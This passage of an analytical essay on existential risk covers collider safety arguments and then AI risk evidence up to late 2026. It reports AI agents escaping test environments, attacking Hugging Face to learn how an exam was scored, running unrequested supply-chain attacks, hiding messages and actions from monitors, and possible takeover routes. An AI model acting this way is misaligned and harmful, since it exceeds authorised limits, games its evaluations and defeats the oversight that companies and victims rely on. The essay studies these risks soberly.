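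To limit the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues use the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies comparable to those of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator, without converting the Moon to strange matter. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before it could do any harm, and RHIC collides gold instead of iron. Collisions between cosmic rays in space could produce slow strangelets, which would later fall into stars and make them explode, but strangelets that decayed within a few years wouldn't reach a star. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) points out that the revised Brookhaven review admits that unfortunate properties of strangelets could invalidate all these limits. The review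 relies mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

The first version of the review had been less careful. Kent reports that it described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Three other physicists put the limit at 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC's planned ten years and said that it would therefore be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Over those 50 million ten-year periods, the expected number of catastrophes would be up to 50 million × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1, which corresponds to a 63% chance of destruction. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. Kent objects that physicists used such weak limits to reassure the public without first asking what risk would be acceptable. He calculates that, to be consistent with radiation-safety policy, the risk could be no more than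 about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

The simple form of the cosmic-ray argument is also flawed because nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) imagine that a disaster sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost all planets would be lifeless, but any observers would live on one of the lucky exceptions and find a long record of safety.

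For most disasters, they avoid the problem by looking at objects that people did not need for their survival. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a ball of strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years. Many stars are also more than 10 billion years old, although a star would capture dangerous particles more easily than a planet. The argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars has the same advantage, since people could have existed without those stars and noticed that they were missing.

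This method doesn't work for vacuum decay. Because it spreads at the speed of light, no warning could arrive before the destruction, so seeing intact stars doesn't show that vacuum decay is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay sterilises regions of space at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region is still intact t years after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, most of the planets that survive long enough to have observers formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 20 times as likely to survive for 6.1 billion years as for 9.1 billion.

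Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of when habitable planets form, and calculated how likely observers would be to live on a planet as young as the Earth.

| Average time between sterilising events (τ) | Chance that an observer's planet formed as late as the Earth |
|---|---|
| 2.5 billion years | 5% |
| 1.6 billion years | 1% |
| 1.1 billion years | 0.1% |

They conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such events happen at most about once in a billion years. They combine this with the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. The risk from colliders is then at most 10⁻¹² a year.

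In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objects that the age argument fails for most disasters, such as asteroid impacts, because they can only destroy planets that already exist. If such disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last until observers appear as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. He is right, but vacuum decay is an exception because it would destroy a region whether or not it contained any planets. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date as evidence about vacuum decay and other planets and stars as evidence about the remaining dangers, and they thank Kent for finding loopholes.

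Kent also disputes the factor of 1,000. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, he says, natural collisions might be only ten times as dangerous as the collider's. That would raise the upper limit on the risk from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Even 10⁻¹² is a thousand times the risk that he thinks radiation-safety policy would permit.

The bound of one event per billion years covers only disasters that would permanently sterilise a planet and whose frequency doesn't depend on human activity. It therefore excludes nuclear war and engineered germs. It also excludes natural disasters that would kill all humans but leave other life. The relevant measure for those is the natural extinction rate. The bound applies to colliders only because equivalent collisions happen more often in nature than in experiments.

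### When the safety argument might be wrong

A very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, and that the argument may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

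In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would have barely changed it.

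Serious mistakes are common enough to make one in a thousand a plausible figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on them. Weapons physicists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, so the 1954 test was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

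*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote CERN's 2008 review, said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can justify that figure as a measure of overall confidence, because the argument behind it could be wrong. If the argument had even a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and there were a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times as high.

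That does not make 10⁻¹⁸ or any other figure the true risk, because nobody knows how to measure P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Jaffe and colleagues similarly say that the assumptions needed to defeat their limits would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. Independent arguments also help, because if two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. The evaporation of black holes and the survival of dense stars are largely separate reasons to think the LHC is safe, although both depend on some of the same physics.

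### The anthropic shadow

Selection effects may also hide natural dangers. The Earth's past cannot contain a recent disaster that would have prevented people from existing, so counting old craters or eruptions might lead us to underestimate how often the worst disasters happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the anthropic shadow.

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of striking during some long period, and the ancestors of humans would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Their chance of surviving the period is then 50% + 5% = 55%. Among planets where they survive, 5/55, or about 9%, have had the disaster. A geologist who relied on records from these planets would put its probability at 9% instead of 50%.

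The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this creates a bias. People know that their ancestors survived, and survival is itself more likely if disasters are rare. Suppose that on a safer planet the disaster has a 10% chance of striking. If we take survival for granted, a record with no disaster is 91% likely on the dangerous planet and 99% likely on the safer one, so it hardly helps us tell them apart. But the chance of both surviving and having such a record is 50% on the dangerous planet and 90% on the safer one. Together, these facts favour the safer planet by 1.8 to 1, the same ratio as if there had been no selection. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have noticed anything if he had died.

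Thomas's argument is persuasive if we ask how likely this particular planet was to survive. It is harder to apply in a universe so large that some observers would exist no matter how dangerous planets were, and philosophers disagree about how to reason in that case. If survival doesn't count as ordinary evidence, we can't use it to conclude that the risk of extinction since 1945 has been at most 3.7% a year.

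### Could people set off an overdue disaster?

Turchin accepts that the anthropic shadow probably shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only ten to a hundred, which would leave millions of years. He is more worried that the Earth is fragile. If it has remained habitable through luck, it may be close to a threshold, and a small human action might push it across, as a light touch can burst an overinflated balloon. His main example is runaway warming, which could raise the average temperature to about 65°C. Four degrees of warming might be enough to trigger this if it happened quickly, even if people assumed it would take 40.

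Something that has survived by luck may or may not be fragile, depending on the kind of luck. One reader contrasted a plane that has flown home full of holes, and may break up on landing, with a tank that every shell has missed, which is as strong as a new one. Turchin agrees that escaping nearby gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space) does not leave a planet more fragile. He thinks the climate, large volcanoes and the vacuum are different because people might be able to disturb them.

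The vacuum is a poor example of fragility, because even if it were close to decay, cosmic rays would be far more likely than a collider to trigger it. The climate is a better example, since people are adding carbon dioxide much faster than most natural processes have done. But the Earth was at least 10°C warmer about 50 million years ago, and the warming did not run away. Turchin would reply that only a lucky planet could have such a record, which brings back the dispute over whether survival counts as evidence. He also argues that today's rapid rise could overwhelm the natural processes that stabilise the climate. Climate scientists can test that possibility without assuming anything about luck. So far, the argument from fragility gives them a reason to investigate but no estimate of the probability.

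### Does the danger rise with more powerful experiments?

These assessments do not show that the danger has risen. Physicists now think that atmospheric ignition was impossible, and there is no good evidence that either collider was dangerous. The danger from strangelets may even have fallen. More energetic collisions create hotter matter, and Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet in such matter to making an ice cube in a furnace. They conclude that the LHC is less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets, and RHIC less likely than the weaker machines before it.

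The record may also be misleadingly reassuring, because it includes only dangers that someone thought of beforehand. The cosmic-ray argument, meanwhile, covers collisions only up to a certain energy. The most energetic cosmic rays observed carry about 10²⁰ electronvolts, a thousand times the energy needed to match the LHC. But the energy available in a collision with a stationary particle rises only as the square root of the cosmic ray's energy, so a collider about 30 times as powerful as the LHC would match the most energetic natural collisions known. Laboratories also routinely cool matter to temperatures far below any known in nature. The cosmic-ray argument can't show that this is safe, although nobody has proposed a plausible way for it to destroy the Earth.

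Faster progress could add to the danger by leaving less time to find mistakes. Three years passed between Teller's suggestion and the Trinity test. CERN's second safety study of the LHC came five years after its first, and in that time physicists worked out what would happen if a black hole were slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

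## What has AI progress up to the end of 2026 shown about the danger?

Evidence about the danger from AI has to come from the AI systems themselves and from the people in charge of them. Physicists could put an upper limit on the danger from colliders because similar collisions happen in nature, but nothing comparable in nature can be used to set a limit for AI. Tests show what AI systems can do, and incidents show what they have done without permission. The reactions of companies and governments show whether people become more careful as the danger grows, as some economic models predict. Good or bad results in one of these areas don't settle the others, because a powerful system may never misbehave and one that does misbehave may be too weak to do much harm.

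### Dangerous abilities

OpenAI grades the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose top grade is "Critical". In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached this grade. In September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the grade, which OpenAI had never given to a model before.

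The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra on simulated networks, with the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. These figures don't show whether Astra attempts such attacks more often than Sol or succeeds at more of them.

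OpenAI got clearer evidence of what AI can do in September, when it ordered teams of AI agents to break out of its own research systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. They did not find an easy way to do this while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into much of the software that runs websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

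The evidence on biology is weaker. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. There are few such attackers, whereas help for novices could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

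In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. Some could use AI, and the rest could use only the internet. On the main measure, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 others (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. With so few successes, the result is also compatible with AI making a beginner nearly three times as likely to succeed. It does count against the tenfold rise in the number of capable people that Sotos imagined, but only for those tasks and the models of mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

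### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI set a large group of agents a cybersecurity exam. OpenAI (2026) said in a notice that the exam gave them no direct internet access. They got out anyway, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, coordinating on a message board they had set up themselves. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and exposed some private data. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

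No one had told the agents to attack another company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, says they did so to steal information that would help them in the exam. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the exam was scored. On either account, they pursued the aim OpenAI had given them by means nobody had authorised. Writers on AI risk had predicted this pattern for decades, though usually in much more powerful machines.

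OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, adds that OpenAI staff had seen signs of uncontrolled behaviour in its most advanced agents weeks before. OpenAI was late to catch a real danger despite this warning, whereas physicists in the last century spent years checking for dangers that turned out not to exist.

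The attack was also a real case in which the dangerous actors were not independent, because hundreds of copies of the same few systems took part while working on the same exam.

People disagree about how serious the attack was. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, and by those standards the attack was minor. It lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI could deactivate the prototype. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels from 0 to 4. Level 1 means that warning signs have appeared only in research, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in real use. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2.

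Russell calls the attack a significant loss of control and says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. In September a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents for a matter of days before regaining it.

### Smaller incidents

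Companies and outside researchers disclosed many other cases in 2026. The examples below come from the Hindustan Times, Mills's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

| System | What it did without permission | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real business whose name resembled its fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
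| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious software package | Real systems installed it |
| OpenAI agents | Posted ChatGPT users' images online | 53 images leaked |
| An OpenAI agent | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly | It never ran them |
| Meta's Muse | Read an employee's private Signal messages | Meta called such cases isolated |
| Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents | Made 31 attempts in five days to open apps on staff accounts | They obtained no data |

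Human error contributed to some of these incidents. Anthropic had told its models to attack fictional targets and had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Better test procedures would prevent such accidents but would do less to stop agents that get around the test, as OpenAI's did.

### More danger, or more use and more disclosure?

Mills says that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. But AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, or more. In experiments where Claude Opus 5.5 could finish its task only by escaping from its test environment, Anthropic found that it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents and two million would produce 30,000, with no change in the model.

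Another weakness of tests, as Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild*, is that they can produce behaviour that may not occur in ordinary use. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, therefore collects reports from people who use AI. Its total for July was more than 300, nearly twice the figure for June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its owner could have the place.

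The near-doubling is less striking because June was quiet and incidents had been almost as frequent in March. The Observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, only 8% more than the March peak of 10.5 a day. If people used AI agents even 10% more in the summer than in March, which seems likely, incidents per use fell.

Publicity affects this count too, because the Observatory includes only what someone notices and posts on X. News of the Hugging Face attack broke in the middle of the record period and probably made people more likely to post. In November some people blamed AI for failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, but investigators traced these to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

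Lists of incidents inside AI companies depend on what the companies choose to publish. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 cases come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply disclose more, so these counts don't show that its models cause more trouble. METR warns that it can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. OpenAI's review of its own past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations by October about cases it would otherwise have missed.

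A rate from a fixed test is better evidence than a count of incidents. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents in a UK AI Security Institute study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If testers repeated the same test on each new model, neither wider use nor greater openness could explain a rise. The simulated supply-chain attacks come closest to such a repeated test, and their rate rose from 6.3% to 29.2% between two models from one company. Although the comparison covers only those two models, with their safeguards off, it suggests that some of the growth in incidents is real.

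### Does danger make people more careful?

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but it now monitors all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

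A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

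All this resembles the behaviour behind the Kuznets curve, in which people give up some output for safety as the danger grows, but the amounts given up were small. The two pauses add up to 25 days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of a doubling, and a complete halt of that length would leave a company's models able to complete tasks only about 87% as long as they otherwise could. OpenAI's pauses covered only part of its work, so their value depends mostly on what its engineers repaired during them.

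METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on, but they had not verified this. The company also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Defence could then speed up along with attack, provided that the defending models don't share the faults of the models they defend against.

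The precautions also came later than in the economic models, in which a planner looks ahead and spends on safety before a disaster. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, but the expensive precautions came after the attack. In effect, the attack was the kind of small disaster that Shovelain and Turchin thought might act as a brake, though people can learn this way only as long as the early failures are small.

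Competition weakened some of the restraint. Anthropic's safety policy used to promise that the company would halt development if it could not control its models' risks. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an article from the AFP news agency, reports that Anthropic removed this promise in 2026, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. The single decision-maker in Jones's models has no such rivals. Anthropic's reasoning may be correct if it is more careful than its rivals, but each rival could also claim to be more careful than the others.

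OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it concluded that the model might be Critical, a category no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The release was restricted, since the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, but it came quickly for a model in that category.

In July more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. At the end of September President Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that spends heavily on safety cannot be sure its competitors will do the same. The leaders of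 Finland and Norway have proposed a stricter measure, a legal ban on selling systems that fail tests of safety and control.

Courts may have more effect than the accord. California and about a dozen other states are suing OpenAI, and California's complaint of 17 November seeks penalties over the Hugging Face attack. Lawsuits can make safety profitable even for a company that cares only about money, but not when the harm would leave no one alive to sue.

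### Proposed routes to extinction

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September over the danger. In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he admitted that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. People who have tried mostly describe an engineered disease, a nuclear war, a machine that takes power, or a gradual surrender of control. All four concern human extinction, and only some versions of the machine takeover would also dismantle the Earth.

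Russell thinks a future AI might use robots to make and spread new germs. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an attack that would release several new pathogens in many places, but it expected humans to plan and carry it out. Anthropic says it refused to help with a research proposal to make chikungunya, a virus carried by mosquitoes, progressively more harmful. The same research could have helped to develop vaccines, so the case does not prove bad intent. It also doesn't show whether the project would have worked, because Anthropic refused the request.

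Even an effective weapon has to reach its victims. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, repeat a claim that a gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed", but distributing it to eight billion people is nearly all of the difficulty. A contagious germ would spread on its own, but to end human life it would still have to reach isolated groups and kill everyone it infected.

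RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. It added that this could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision to launch, or if AI gained unauthorised access. Russell suggests that AI could act indirectly, by persuading people to start a war or by hacking into warning systems. The safeguards on the weapons would not stop a launch prompted by a convincing false alarm, because the order would come from the people entitled to give it. In 1979 and 1983 people doubted their computers' false alarms, but they might find that harder if an AI could also invent supporting evidence. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so it is more likely to cause the collapse of civilisation than extinction.

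The third route needs a machine far more capable than people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for it in these steps:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and engineers can enlarge a computer far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain.
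2. A superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals.
3. With present methods, those goals are very likely to be wrong.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

MIRI expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like today's methods. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into paper-clip factories.

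The Hugging Face agents pursued a goal with persistence and great ingenuity, which supports the second step. They offer less support for the third, because their goal, a good result in an exam, was close to the one OpenAI had given them. The fault lay in the means they chose. A more powerful system with the same fault could still be very dangerous, as the paper-clip machine shows. Nothing in 2026 tested the fourth step, since no superintelligence exists.

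Catastrophe could also come gradually, without an attack. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, observes in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already let AI make decisions, including whom to kill in war, and give it more power as it automates more of the economy. Broad and Metz describe how this process could end, with machines hoarding the world's resources and leaving people without food, housing or medicine. Counting incidents would give no warning of this, because people would have authorised every step.

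### The sceptics

Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that such dangers are "very far away". He has no doubt that a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions is a greater worry than an AI doing the same. Judging by the record so far, he is right, since viruses have killed millions of people while escaped AI agents have leaked data. But the two dangers overlap if AI helps someone make the virus. Russell also expects human misuse to be the larger risk for the next year or two.

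Others argue that the warnings serve AI companies' interests. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, calls the arguments science fiction that helps the companies recruit. Some sceptics add that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and attract investors, while both OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to sell shares to the public. The companies do have these motives, but they also have reason to play the danger down, because lawsuits, pauses and cancelled releases cost them money. Their interests are therefore a poor guide to whether the warnings are true.

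Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, says that many people in the field interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. A prediction made before the evidence deserves more credit than an explanation made up afterwards. But "AI will do things that nobody authorised" is a loose prediction that would fit both a removal from a gym waiting list and the first stage of a takeover. To distinguish their theory from the view that AI is merely unreliable software, they would have to say what they expect next and what would change their minds.

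Amodei made such a prediction in September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Some experts told the Associated Press that the idea was far-fetched because the internet is too divided for one attacker to seize.

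### The step nobody has seen

Agents have broken out of test environments, attacked real companies, worked together in groups of hundreds and hidden messages from their overseers. But no AI system is known to have kept control of computers, money or weapons while people were trying to take them back. The July agents acted while OpenAI was not watching, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype once it understood what had happened. An AI-run botnet that survived a determined effort to remove it would be the first clear example of an AI system resisting removal.

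Extinction would require still more. No AI acting on its own has caused mass deaths, and one that tried to kill everyone would have to reach people in the most remote places. It would also need people to run its power stations and make its chips until robots could replace them. The AI systems of 2026 would therefore not outlast humanity for long, but this dependence would protect people only from a system that acted to preserve itself.

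## What do expert estimates of the risk show?

Nobody can calculate the total risk the way an insurer can for house fires, but experts can estimate it. In one of the best-known estimates, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving to 2100 in his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord published his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.

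In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, took part. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a series of surveys of AI researchers, including those of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

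Some people at AI companies gave much higher figures in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a figure that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

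| Date | Respondents | Event | Period | Estimate | Yearly risk if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Martin Rees | End of civilisation | To 2100 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2008 | Participants at the Oxford conference | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% | 0.23% |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| 2022 | Experts in the tournament | Human extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
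| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.013% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
| 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Human extinction caused by AI | 10 years | Above 10% | Above 1% |
| 2026 | Marcus Williams (reported) | Human extinction caused by AI, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 70% | 33% |

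The figures from groups are medians, and none of them concerns the dismantling of the Earth. The last column gives the yearly risk, assuming it is the same every year. If p is the chance of catastrophe over T years, the yearly risk h satisfies (1 − h)^T = 1 − p. For Ord's estimate, h = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%.

The risk need not be the same every year. One in 6 over a century would also result from a yearly risk that started at 0.02% and doubled every twenty years to reach 0.65%, or from the same yearly risks in reverse order. A total for the century therefore can't show whether the danger is rising. Hubinger does not expect an even spread, since Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models low. If all of a 10% risk over his ten years came in the second half, it would be about 2% a year in those five years.

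Many public statements can't be converted, because some name no period and others concern an event vaguer than extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without saying by when. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Amodei's 25% beside estimates of extinction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%), but Amodei was estimating the chance that things would go very badly.

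### Natural and human-made risk

Ord put the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the century at about 1 in 10,000 and the human-made risk at about 1 in 6, which is some 1,700 times as high. Of the human-made risks, he put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. His estimate of natural risk works out to about one in a million a year, close to the tightest upper limit that he and his colleagues derived from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. There is no comparable record for the human-made risks, so those estimates depend mostly on his judgement.

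The lowest total in the table, the superforecasters' 1%, still implies that people have become the main source of danger. It amounts to about 1 in 7,800 a year, which is higher than even the most cautious upper limit on the risk of natural extinction, 1 in 14,000 a year. So even the least worried group thinks the risk has risen since the time when only nature could have ended humanity, but this doesn't show whether it has kept rising in recent years.

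### Have the same people become more worried?

The yearly figures in the table for 2020 to 2023 are all lower than those for 2003 and 2008, and the figures for 2026 are much higher. But the respondents differ from row to row, and so do the events. To show that people who follow the danger think it is growing, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question as AI advanced.

AI Impacts put the same question to a different group of researchers in each survey. The median answer was 5% in all three years, except on one version of the question, where it was 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers thought machines would probably outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but their median risk estimate stayed the same. This is less reassuring than it looks because most versions of the question have no deadline, so the same total risk could apply to fewer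 years, making the yearly risk higher. People also like round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many respondents change their minds.

The closest thing to a test that follows the same people over time is an experiment that began in spring 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger. In effect, these three expected the kind of restraint that produces a Kuznets curve.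 Eight weeks is too short to show a trend, but the small changes overall did not show growing alarm.

The 2008 survey shows why comparing groups from different years can be misleading. Its respondents thought that weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, were as likely to cause extinction as superintelligent AI, at 5% each. The 2022 tournament concentrated on AI, germs and nuclear weapons. By then, the people who worry about extinction had largely turned away from nanotechnology, although nobody had shown it to be safe.

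A better series may come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys its members repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is about how much AI will matter, so someone could make it while expecting either a very good outcome or a very bad one.

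### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe, is the longest series of judgements about global danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) set it at 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January 2026. According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), this was four seconds closer than the previous setting and the closest since the Clock began in 1947. The reasons included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation.

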